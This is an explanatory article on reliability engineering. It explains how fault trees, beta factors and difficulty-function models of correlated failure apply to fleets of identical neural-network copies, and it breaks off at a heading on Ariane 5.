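# Independent and common-mode failure in neural networks and their identical copies

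## How fault trees and block diagrams combine failure rates

Two components fail independently when the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. They suffer a common-mode failure when a single cause makes both fail in the same way. An independent backup can cut the chance of losing a function a thousandfold, but a backup that always fails along with the original doesn't reduce it at all. Engineers developed the calculations for backups around hardware such as valves, relays and pumps. These calculations are now relevant to neural networks too, because companies run thousands of identical copies of one trained network at once.

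Reliability engineers estimate how often a system will fail from how often its components fail, because the system failures that matter most, such as reactor meltdowns and lost spacecraft, are too rare to yield a frequency, whereas pumps and relays break often enough to count. The usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that cause it. Fault trees date from the early 1960s, and *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists the US aviation and nuclear regulators among the bodies that require them. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that NASA came to them late because an early calculation for the Apollo moon missions gave so low a probability of success that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

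### Failure rates and failures on demand

A component's failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Suppose the rate stays constant, and cut a period of t hours into n short slices. The component survives each slice with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, so it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices shrink, this tends to

R(t) = exp(−λt)

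where R(t) is the component's reliability, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−λt), and when that is small it is very nearly λt. A pump that fails once per 100,000 hours on average, and has to run for 1,000 hours, fails with a probability of 0.00995 by the exact formula and 0.01 by the shortcut. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the error of the shortcut below 5% for any failure probability under 0.1.

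A constant failure rate is a strong assumption, because it means that a pump with ten years of service is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that this requires parts that do not wear out and trial running before delivery that has weeded out every part with a manufacturing defect. Vesely and colleagues recommend the formula for order-of-magnitude results, and more elaborate distributions for anyone who needs accuracy better than a factor of ten.

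Some equipment, such as a relief valve or an emergency pump, does nothing until it is needed. The natural measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand, p, which is the chance that it fails when called on once. Over n demands, it works every time with probability (1 − p)^n and fails at least once with a probability of roughly np. For standby equipment, p can be calculated from the failure rate. An idle pump can break without anyone noticing and stay broken until the next test. If engineers test it every T hours, the average chance that it is broken when needed is λT/2, where λ is now the number of failures per hour of waiting. A pump that breaks 2.8 times per million hours of waiting and is tested every 30 days fails on about 1 demand in 1,000.

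### The fault tree

An example is a cooling system with two pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and one power supply that feeds both. Each pump fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the supply on 1 in 100,000. The pump figure is realistic. Vesely and colleagues reprint failure data from WASH-1400, a 1975 US reactor safety study, that put the chance of a pump failing to start at 1 in 1,000, with a range from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

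The analyst starts from the failure of the whole system, called the top event, which here is "no cooling when the plant calls for it". The analyst then writes down its immediate causes, which are failure of the supply or failure of both pumps. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any one of its inputs occurs, while an AND gate does so only if all of its inputs occur. The tree therefore has an OR gate under the top event, and the inputs to that gate are the supply failure and an AND gate that joins the failures of pump A and pump B. These three component failures are the basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

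The numbers then travel upward. For the AND gate the general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and if the pumps fail independently, the chance that B fails given that A has failed is simply the chance that B fails. The rule becomes a plain multiplication: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. For the OR gate,

P(S or AB) = P(S) + P(AB) − P(S and AB)

where S is the supply failure and AB the failure of both pumps. The last term stops the sum from counting the same event twice, and it is the product of two small numbers, here 1 in 100 billion. Analysts drop it and add. The system fails on about 10 demands in a million because of the supply and 1 in a million because of the pumps, 11 in all.

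The supply accounts for 91% of that total, although it is a hundred times more reliable than either pump. A third pump would cut the pumps' contribution to 1 in a billion but barely change the total, while a second, independent supply would cut the total by a factor of about eleven. Fault trees are often this uneven. In many past analyses, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the probability of the top event.

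Analysts handle larger trees by listing their minimal cut sets. A cut set is any set of component failures that brings the system down, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do so. The cooling system's minimal cut sets are the supply alone and pumps A and B together. The supply plus pump A is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because losing the supply is enough. To calculate the system's failure probability, the analyst multiplies the component probabilities within each minimal cut set, then adds the products. Vesely and colleagues do this for a pressure tank with a pump, relays and a timer, and find 3 minimal cut sets with one component and 10 with two.

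Smaller cut sets usually contribute more to the system's failure probability. If each component fails about once in 1,000 demands, a single-component cut set contributes about 10⁻³, a pair 10⁻⁶ and a triple 10⁻⁹. Real trees can have over a million minimal cut sets, and the software commonly discards any whose probability falls below a cutoff, such as 10⁻¹².

### The same system as a block diagram

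*Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (Ahmed, Hasan and Tahar, 2016) defines a reliability block diagram as a set of blocks and connecting lines in which the system functions as long as at least one path of working components runs from input to output. In the diagram for the cooling system, the path runs through the supply and then splits into two branches, one through pump A and one through pump B.

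Components in series must all work, so their reliabilities multiply: R = R₁ × R₂ × … A group of components in parallel fails only if every component fails, so the probabilities of failure multiply: R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)… The pair of pumps has a reliability of 1 − 0.001², or 0.999999. Putting the pair in series with a supply of reliability 0.99999 gives a system reliability of 0.999989, or 11 failures per million demands, which matches the fault tree.

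Between series and parallel lies the arrangement in which at least k out of n identical components must work. Its reliability is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i components are the working ones. Suppose the plant grows, so that it needs two pumps at once, and the owner installs three. The system now loses cooling if any two pumps fail. There are three such pairs, so the pumps' contribution is about three times that of the original pair.

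| Pumps installed | Pumps needed | Failures from the pumps, per million demands | Failures with the supply included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 |

Every row assumes that the components fail independently. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, states this assumption explicitly for the series rule.

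### Where the rates come from

The best source for a component's failure rate is a record of the same component in the same kind of service. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the alternatives from best to worst: service records of a similar design, life tests on the component or a similar one, the supplier's own data, specialised databases, and standard handbooks. In a life test, engineers run many units until some fail, sometimes under extra stress so that they fail sooner.

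Failure rates are often based on little recorded data. Vesely and colleagues write, "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)". One entry in the Space Shuttle data is for leakage of a burst disk, a plate that ruptures to relieve pressure. The entry lists no recorded failures and no recorded hours of exposure, but it gives a rate of 2.55 per 100,000 hours, or a probability of 0.0055 over 217.5 hours. Such figures are based on expert judgment as well as historical data. The entry also has an error factor of 15, so the analysts allow for a true rate 15 times above or below their middle estimate.

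If a component has gone through n trials without failing, its probability of failure is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p for small p. If the true value were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The same reasoning bounds a failure rate at about 3/T after T hours without a failure.

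It takes about 3,000 starts without a failure to support the figure of 1 in 1,000 for a pump, and 300,000 to support the figure for the supply. Showing by test that both pumps fail together on only 1 demand in a million would take 3 million demands on the pair, which no test programme for a cooling system could carry out. The fault tree reaches a figure of that size by multiplying the failure rates of the two pumps, each supported by a few thousand starts. Nearly all of the claimed reliability therefore comes from the multiplication, so it matters a great deal whether the multiplication is valid.

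### What the multiplication needs

It needs parts with a definite failed state, rates measured under the conditions of use, and independence.

In the formal definition by Nicoletti and colleagues, every basic event has the value 1 if the component has failed and 0 if it works. Real pumps weaken gradually, so someone has to decide when a pump counts as failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines failure as the loss of the ability "to function within acceptance criteria". For a cooling pump the criterion could be a minimum flow, and a pump that delivers slightly less counts as failed even though it is still turning. Someone also has to decide what belongs to the component. If the pump's failure record includes blackouts, a tree with a separate power supply would count the blackouts twice. The analyst can choose how finely to divide the system, but Vesely and colleagues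 say the analyst should stop at components for which failure data exist and assume no knowledge of what happens inside them.

A component's failure rate depends on how the component is used as well as on the component itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using a rate that matches the application, the operating environment, the idle environment and the failure mode in the fault tree. Three thousand starts without a failure in cold, filtered water are weak evidence about starts in hot water with silt in it. They warn that the uncertainty from a poor match can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the rate. The rule of three covers only the statistical uncertainty.

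Independence is the demanding assumption. Adding probabilities at an OR gate never understates the result, however the inputs depend on each other, but multiplying them at an AND gate can. If pump B fails whenever pump A does, the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what multiplication gives. Even if B fails in only one of every hundred cases where A fails, the pair fails on 10 demands in a million instead of 1, and contributes as much as the power supply. Nobody would notice this dependence from the pumps' individual records, which would still show 1 failure in 1,000 demands for each.

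Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one component's failure makes another's less likely. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives the example of two machines that shake or heat each other, so that when one breaks down, conditions improve for the other. But he considers positive dependence the usual concern, as do Vesely and colleagues in the nuclear manual. They call independence "an optimal condition" and caution that the true figures for pairs and larger cut sets may be considerably higher than calculated.

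### Common-cause and common-mode failure

The IAEA defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components because of a single event or cause. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the components also fail in the same way. If a flood shorts the motor of one pump and jams a valve on the other, the failures have a common cause but different modes. Usage varies between industries. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary page for oil and gas drilling that follows a 2013 ISO report, defines common-mode failures as any failures that occur in the same way, even from different causes. The IAEA's definition is more useful for judging a backup, because what matters is whether a single cause can make both components fail.

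IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) describes the auxiliary feedwater system of a nuclear plant at Surry, Virginia. The system had three pump trains, two driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine. This arrangement should be more reliable than three identical pumps, since the turbine-driven one would keep running if electricity were lost. But analysts found that all three were vulnerable to steam binding, in which vapour fills a pump so that it can no longer move liquid, however the pump is driven. They added steam binding to the fault tree as a separate event. That is the cleanest remedy when the cause has been identified. For causes that nobody has listed, engineers use numerical models of dependence, which estimate how often components fail together without specifying why.

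Rausand splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. In his example of two pressure sensors on one pipe connection, the root cause is the solid matter that plugs the connection, and the coupling factor is that both sensors depend on that connection. He says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff or location.

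Vesely and colleagues turn that search into a procedure. The analyst labels each component by manufacturer, location, sensitivity to heat or flooding, and so on, then picks out every minimal cut set whose members all share a label in some category. Pumps A and B, which come from one factory and sit in one room, would be picked out. Vesely and colleagues call the next step, judging which of these cut sets deserve action, the hardest and slowest. They also advise against dropping large cut sets merely because the product of their failure probabilities is tiny, if a shared cause could set off every failure in them. Under independence, four pumps from one factory all fail together about once in a trillion demands, so a program with a cutoff might discard the combination even though one bad batch of bearings could make all four fail.

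Nuclear regulators have worried about identical equipment for decades. NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in the US regulator's catalogue of unresolved safety problems, began as a concern about common-mode failure of identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions. Thousands of servers running the same neural network fit that description more closely than pumps do.

### Neural networks and their copies

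A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and large networks have billions of them. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and the developer then keeps them constant. A run is one pass of the network on one input. A language model produces text piece by piece. The software usually picks each piece at random, using probabilities that the network computes, so two runs on the same input can give different answers.

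A developer loads the same weights onto many machines to serve many users or equip many vehicles, and each deployed instance is a copy. In April 2024, users complained that the Claude 3 models from the AI company Anthropic had got worse since their launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, that tens of thousands of identical servers all load one model file, unchanged since the launch, and run exactly the same software. Such copies share their weights, their training and the program around them, but differ in the machine they run on, the inputs they receive and their random draws. Unlike two pumps from one factory, which have slightly different castings and grow more different as they wear, two copies have exactly the same weights, which do not wear. Any fault that training has left in the weights is therefore present in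 every copy from the first day.

Two questions determine whether the pump calculation applies to such a system. The first is whether a neural network contains parts with definite failed states and their own failure rates, so that an engineer could draw a fault tree of its internals. The second is whether thousands of copies running at once fail independently.

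## Probability models of failures that are not independent

One number, the error correlation ρ, measures how far two components depart from independence. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. To see where it enters the pump calculation, let A be 1 when the first pump fails and 0 when it works, let B do the same for the second pump, and let each fail with probability p. The covariance of A and B is P(both fail) − p², which is the excess of double failures over what multiplication predicts. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is √(p(1 − p)). So

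ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and, solved for the double failure,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the product that the fault tree computes. The second term is just as large when ρ equals p/(1 − p), which is almost equal to p for a reliable component. For pumps that fail on 1 demand in 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 therefore doubles the rate of double failures. A correlation of 0.01, which would be treated as zero in most statistical work, raises the rate from 1 to 11 per million demands, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 101. At a given correlation, multiplication underestimates double failures by a larger factor when the components are more reliable. If each pump failed only once in 100,000 demands, a correlation of 0.01 would make double failures a thousand times as frequent as multiplication predicts.

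Negative dependence can lower the chance of a double failure by much less than positive dependence can raise it. That chance cannot fall below zero, so ρ cannot fall below −p/(1 − p). Compared with independence, the strongest negative dependence between the original pumps removes one double failure per million demands, while the strongest positive dependence adds 999.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually express dependence through the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that strike all its redundant twins too. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the model to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975, and consider it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits the failure rate in two:

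λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that a component suffers alone, and the second covers failures that it shares. The same split works for a probability of failure on demand. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, each pump fails alone on 9 demands in 10,000 and both fail together on 1 in 10,000. The pair therefore fails with a probability of

((1 − β)p)² + βp = 0.00000081 + 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 demands, where independence promised once in a million. For a pair of reliable components β and ρ are nearly the same number, which is why a correlation of 0.1 gave the same 101 failures per million.

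Applied to the cooling system, the model changes the value of every backup:

| Pumps installed | Pumps needed | Pump failures per million demands, if independent | Pump failures with β = 0.1 | With β = 0.1 and the supply included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 102 | 112 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 110 |

If the pumps fail independently, the shared power supply causes 91% of the system's failures, and adding a second supply cuts the total by a factor of eleven. If a shared cause can also disable both pumps, the pumps cause 91% of the failures, and a second supply cuts the total by only about 9%. Adding a third pump barely reduces the total. This is because the beta-factor model assumes, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, that a shared cause always disables every channel, meaning every redundant subsystem that can perform the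 function.

Two models relax the beta-factor model's assumption that a shared cause disables every component in a group. The alpha-factor model gives separate probabilities to failure events that disable exactly one, two, three or more components. O'Connor and Mosleh trace it to 1987 in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. The multiple-Greek-letter model keeps beta and adds parameters for the chance that a failure that has reached a second component also reaches a third, a fourth and so on.

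A value for beta can come from expert judgement, a checklist or operating records. In 1987 Humphreys proposed a checklist that scores eight factors, including separation, similarity, procedures and training, and converts the total into a beta between 0.1% and 30%. The safety standard IEC 61508 uses 37 questions to set beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that even designers find many of these questions hard to answer and that nobody has explained the scores.

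Failure records are better where they exist, and the US nuclear industry has kept them for decades. According to *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), the industry's database includes a common-cause failure only if the components belong to one system, fail or deteriorate close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt, and the rest of their group is susceptible to the same cause. It excludes failures caused by equipment outside the components, such as a shared power supply, because the fault tree already accounts for that equipment's failure. The alpha factor αₖ is the number of events that disabled k components divided by the number of all failure events. The general figure for pairs fell from about 0.04 in the records of 1991–2005 to 0.02 in those of 1997–2015.

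The values behind that average vary widely. Ma and Kvarfordt give a figure of 0.15 for water-intake screens that clog in extreme conditions. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha factor of 0.0107 for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, but 0.035 among failures with an environmental cause. An event that disables both pumps counts as one event but two pump failures, so an alpha factor of 0.0107 corresponds to a beta of about 0.02. With that beta, the two cooling pumps would fail together on about 22 demands in a million, far fewer than the 101 in the table but still more than twenty times the number expected if they failed independently.

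Even this database has few recent events. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in US plants in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, of which only two were complete failures of a whole group. They expect the estimates to become increasingly difficult to make because there are so few failures.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, suggests that beta may change when components improve, since the work that makes one channel more reliable may not remove the shared faults. Suppose better maintenance prevents 90% of the failures that affect only one cooling pump and none of the shared ones. Each pump then fails on 1.9 demands in 10,000 instead of 10, and beta rises from 0.1 to 0.53, but the pair still fails once in 10,000 demands. An analyst who kept the old beta would estimate fewer than one failure per 50,000 demands. Littlewood found little hard evidence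 about which faults such work removes.

Anyone who takes beta from the records assumes that a ratio observed in other plants holds in this one, as O'Connor and Mosleh note. For copies of a program, the ratio can lie far outside the usual range, and it is 1 for design faults when all the copies receive the same demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modeling software design diversity* that replicating a program replicates its design faults, so a demand that makes one copy fail makes them all fail.

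### Inputs that are harder than others

Beta measures the share of failures that coincide but doesn't explain why they do. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, offered an explanation for software. They considered a system in which several teams separately write programs for the same task and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. They showed that programs written independently don't necessarily fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would.

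Their model has two ingredients. The first is the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system meets in use and how often it meets each. The second is the difficulty function θ(x), which for each input x is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. A version's average failure probability p is the average of θ over the profile, written E[θ]. Now fix an input x and choose two versions at random. Nothing connects the two choices, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

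P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty function, a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. A variance is never negative. It is zero only if every input is exactly as hard as every other, and Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

Two events can be dependent even when neither influences the other. For example, two coins might each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the same condition applies to both coins and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, or 0.26. Seeing the first coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, which raises the probability of tails on the second coin from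 0.5 to 0.52. In the same way, when one program fails, its failure is evidence that the input was hard, and so that a second program will fail on it too.

Comparing this formula with the one for ρ gives

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

so the error correlation is the variance of the difficulty function, divided by the largest variance that a function with the same average could have.

The effect is large even when no input is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which, on 99% of inputs, no version fails, and on each of the rest at most one version in ten fails. The average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduces it about a hundredfold, but would reduce it more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent.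 On inputs where more than half the versions fail, each additional pair of voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The argument also applies to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Littlewood describes such a model, which Hughes published in 1987, and the standby pumps are a simple example. If engineers test both pumps on the same day every T hours, the chance that a given pump is broken rises from 0 just after a test to about λT just before the next. The average is λT/2, so multiplying the two pumps' averages gives (λT)²/4 as the chance that both are broken. But both pumps are least reliable at the same time, so the correct figure is the average of the square, (λT)²/3. This is a third higher, even though neither pump has affected the other and no flood or bad batch of bearings has damaged both.

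What if the two versions come from different methods? Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose two image classifiers each fail half the time on a hard 2% of images and never on the rest, so that each fails on 1% of images overall. If the same images are hard for both, they fail together on 1 image in 200. If their hard images overlap only by chance, they fail together on 1 in 10,000, as they would if their failures were independent. If one fails only at night and the other only in bright glare, they never fail together. Littlewood doubts that designers will often get a negative covariance, but he shows that two versions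 with the same difficulty function are the worst case. Two runs of one network always have the same difficulty function.

### Repeated runs of one network

For runs of a single network, θ(x) is the probability that the software's random draws lead to a failure on input x. In the model of Eckhardt and Lee, any given program either always or never fails on x, and θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn from the population fails on x. Littlewood contrasts such programs with pumps, which can fail today in conditions where they worked yesterday. A network with random outputs resembles a pump in this respect. The model also assumes that two runs on the same input fail independently. This is plausible for a network because the software draws new random numbers for each run, provided that "input" covers everything that reaches the network, including any hidden instructions and retrieved documents.

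Consider three networks that each fail on 1% of runs:

| Difficulty function | Both of two runs fail | Chance that the second run fails if the first has | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 200 | 50% | 0.49 |
| θ = 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 100 | 100% | 1 |

A test that runs each input once cannot distinguish these networks, since all three score 99%, but they differ in whether asking again will help. Removing the random draws, so that the same input always gives the same output, turns any network into the third kind, because θ(x) can then only be 0 or 1. Experiments that run one model many times are needed to find where real models fall between these extremes.

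In the middle row, two runs halve the failure rate only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can recognise the right answer when one of the runs produces it. With a majority vote among three runs, the network still fails half the time on its hard inputs, so the overall failure rate stays at exactly 1%. If θ were 0.6 on those inputs, voting would increase the failure rate.

Correlation also limits what many runs can reveal about a network. Suppose a tester runs it N times and takes the share of runs that failed as an estimate of its failure rate. If the runs are independent, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the covariances between the pairs add to it, and the variance becomes

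p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The effective number of runs is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the effective number of independent runs approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the ceiling is ten. Ten runs are then equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. The ceiling is about two for the network in the middle row of the table, so a budget for estimating its failure rate is better used on new inputs than on more runs of the old ones.

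The effective number applies to averages and is a poor guide to the chance that every run fails. Ten runs of the network in the middle row all fail on about 1 input in 51,000, much less often than two independent runs would. Another network might always fail on about 0.5% of inputs and fail 0.5% of the time on all the others. It has the same 1% average and the same correlation of 0.49, and two runs of it also both fail on 1 input in 200. But ten runs of it all fail on 1 input in 200 as well, because almost every input on which two runs both fail is one on which the network always fails. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about summarizing dependence in a single coefficient, so they worked with the whole difficulty function. ρ is enough for pairs of runs, but for larger groups it leaves out what matters most, which is whether the network often fails or always fails on the hard inputs.

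### A fleet of a thousand copies

It is tempting to conclude that a thousand copies of one network must fail together, since they all have the same faults. The mathematics doesn't support this. Var(θ) entered the formula because both versions received the same input. If two copies receive separate inputs X₁ and X₂, each drawn independently from one known and fixed operational profile, then

P(both fail) = E[θ(X₁)] × E[θ(X₂)] = p²

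This holds even for a network that always fails on the same 1% of inputs, because its copies receive those inputs at different times. Engineers call such a failure systematic, meaning that design or training has built it in and that it recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. Littlewood and colleagues argue that systematic failures are as random as any others, because nobody can predict which demand will come next. Identical weights alone therefore do not correlate failures. Failures become correlated only if many copies meet the triggering conditions at once, or if the profile or the failure rate is uncertain.

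Copies can fail together most directly when they receive the same input. Thousands of people may paste the same news story into a chatbot on the same morning, or an attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one copy may send it to all the others. The difficulty function then applies to the fleet as it did to repeated runs. If θ = 1 for an input, every copy that receives it fails.

Shared conditions have a weaker effect, but they are harder to avoid. A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots might average one failure a day, with each robot having a 0.0005 probability of failing on an ordinary day and a 0.0505 probability on the one day in a hundred when it snows everywhere. The fleet would average one failure every two days in normal weather and about fifty on a snowy day. The correlation between two robots on a random day is only 0.025, which would be easy to overlook in a study of two robots. But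 by the effective-number formula, a day's record from the whole fleet gives only as much information about the average failure rate as a record from 39 independent robots.

A defective update can make machines fail together without a particular input or weather condition to trigger the failure. When the developer replaces the weights on every machine in one night, a fault in the new weights that affects most inputs reaches the whole fleet by morning, so the beta factor for that cause is close to 1.

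Uncertainty about the true failure rate also links failures, but through the analyst's knowledge rather than through the machines. Littlewood and Miller noticed that inputs and programs are interchangeable in the mathematics. Two programs given the same input of unknown difficulty fail together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts, and one program of unknown quality likewise fails on two separate inputs more often than the product predicts. Littlewood explains for hardware that a failure on the first occasion suggests the component is weak. All the copies in a fleet are the same program, so a failure in one copy raises the estimated failure rate of every other copy.

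Suppose that, after testing, a developer is 90% sure that a fleet of 1,000 copies will average 0.5 failures a day, but sees a 10% chance that it will average 5.5. The expected number is one a day. If these were pumps, each with its own 10% chance of being bad, the good and bad pumps would largely even out, and the fleet would almost certainly average between 0.9 and 1.1 failures a day. The copies cannot even out in this way because they are either all good or all bad. However, the developer learns about them faster, because every run of every copy is evidence about the same weights. As long as the inputs are independent and their distribution does not change, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, whether one copy made them all or a thousand copies made three each.

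The effect of dependence between failures is clearest in two extreme fleets. Each has 1,000 copies, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000, so both fleets average one failure a day. In the first fleet the copies fail independently, while in the second they all fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fails on other days.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
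| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more failures | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a first year with no failure | practically zero | 69% |

If each failure costs a fixed sum, such as a refund, the two fleets cost the same in the long run. But if the operator can cover for failed copies with spares, nine spares would be enough for the first fleet on all but one day in about 25,000 years. Spares would not help the second fleet, because they would run the same weights and fail with the rest.

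The second fleet also has the better record until it fails. After a year without a failure, its operator could count 365,000 days of service by individual copies and use the rule of three to put each copy's daily chance of failure below 1 in 120,000, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The rule requires independent trials, but the copies' failures have a correlation of 1, so each day counts as one trial rather than a thousand. With 365 trials, the operator can claim only that the daily chance is below about 1 in 120.

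Real fleets probably lie between the two. If the beta factor for the 1,000 copies were 0.1, the fleet would have nine isolated failures every ten days and lose all its copies at once about once every 27 years. Its records would very probably look like those of the first fleet for years.

These formulas take the value of ρ or β as given. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they assumed several distributions and compared the results. For repeated runs, ρ can be estimated by running each input twice, then putting the share of runs that fail and the share of inputs on which both runs fail into the formula for ρ. Showing that the correlation is close to zero takes far more testing, which is also an obstacle in safety analyses of whole networks. For fleets, a laboratory test of this kind measures only the part of the correlation that comes from the inputs. Measuring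 the effects of snow, a popular prompt or a bad update requires records from fleets that have encountered them, and nobody has kept such records for neural networks as long as nuclear plants have kept them for pumps.

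## Evidence from conventional software: identical backups and separately written versions

Software was the first engineered component that does not wear out and can be copied exactly. A neural network's weights share both properties, so conventional software is the closest precedent for a fleet of identical networks. Engineers have tried to protect against software failures by installing a second copy of the same program and by having another team write a second program for the same task.

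### Random and systematic failures

The safety standard IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a corroded contact or a worn bearing. Units fail this way at different, unpredictable times, so analysts can estimate a failure rate from records of many units and use it in a fault tree. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or code.

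For software, the standard mostly sets requirements for the development process, which get stricter as the program's task gets more critical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, consider this reasonable in principle. But they found little hard evidence that the prescribed practices work, and no agreement among the standard's users about how reliable a program can be assumed to be if its developers followed them.

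The standard does offer a way to quantify the reliability of existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table from an optional annex. The strictest of the standard's four safety levels requires 300,000 failure-free demands, or 3 billion failure-free hours of continuous operation, at 95% confidence. These figures again come from the rule of three, applied to a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand and a rate of 1 in a billion per hour. A single machine would need about 340,000 years to accumulate the hours. DO-178C, the corresponding document for aircraft software, rejects such numbers and does not assign a failure rate to a program developed to one of its levels.

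### Whether a program has a failure probability

Daniels and Tudor think DO-178C is right about this. They point out that programs don't corrode or suffer fatigue, and they say a program's reliability is either 1 or 0.

In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect but, like Littlewood and colleagues, argue that the randomness lies in which inputs arrive. Nothing in a program breaks, but if it receives K inputs an hour and handles each wrongly with probability p, it fails like a pump with a constant failure rate of λ = Kp. For example, a flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second and fails on one in a trillion has a failure rate of 3.6 per 100 million hours.

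This comparison requires p to stay the same from one input to the next, and Daniels and Tudor give examples in which it doesn't. A program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. If a program that mishandles 29 February had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

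These examples show that p can't be assumed constant, but an engineer who doesn't know whether a program contains a calendar fault is still uncertain about when it will fail, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the natural way to describe that uncertainty. In a fleet, every copy reads the same calendar, so a leap-year fault would make them all fail on the same day, however different their other inputs were. Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies for an hour each isn't equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because the one-hour runs give no assurance that any copy will survive its second hour. Pooling the runs of many copies is therefore safe only for failures that don't depend on how long a copy has been running.

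### Ariane 5 Flight 501

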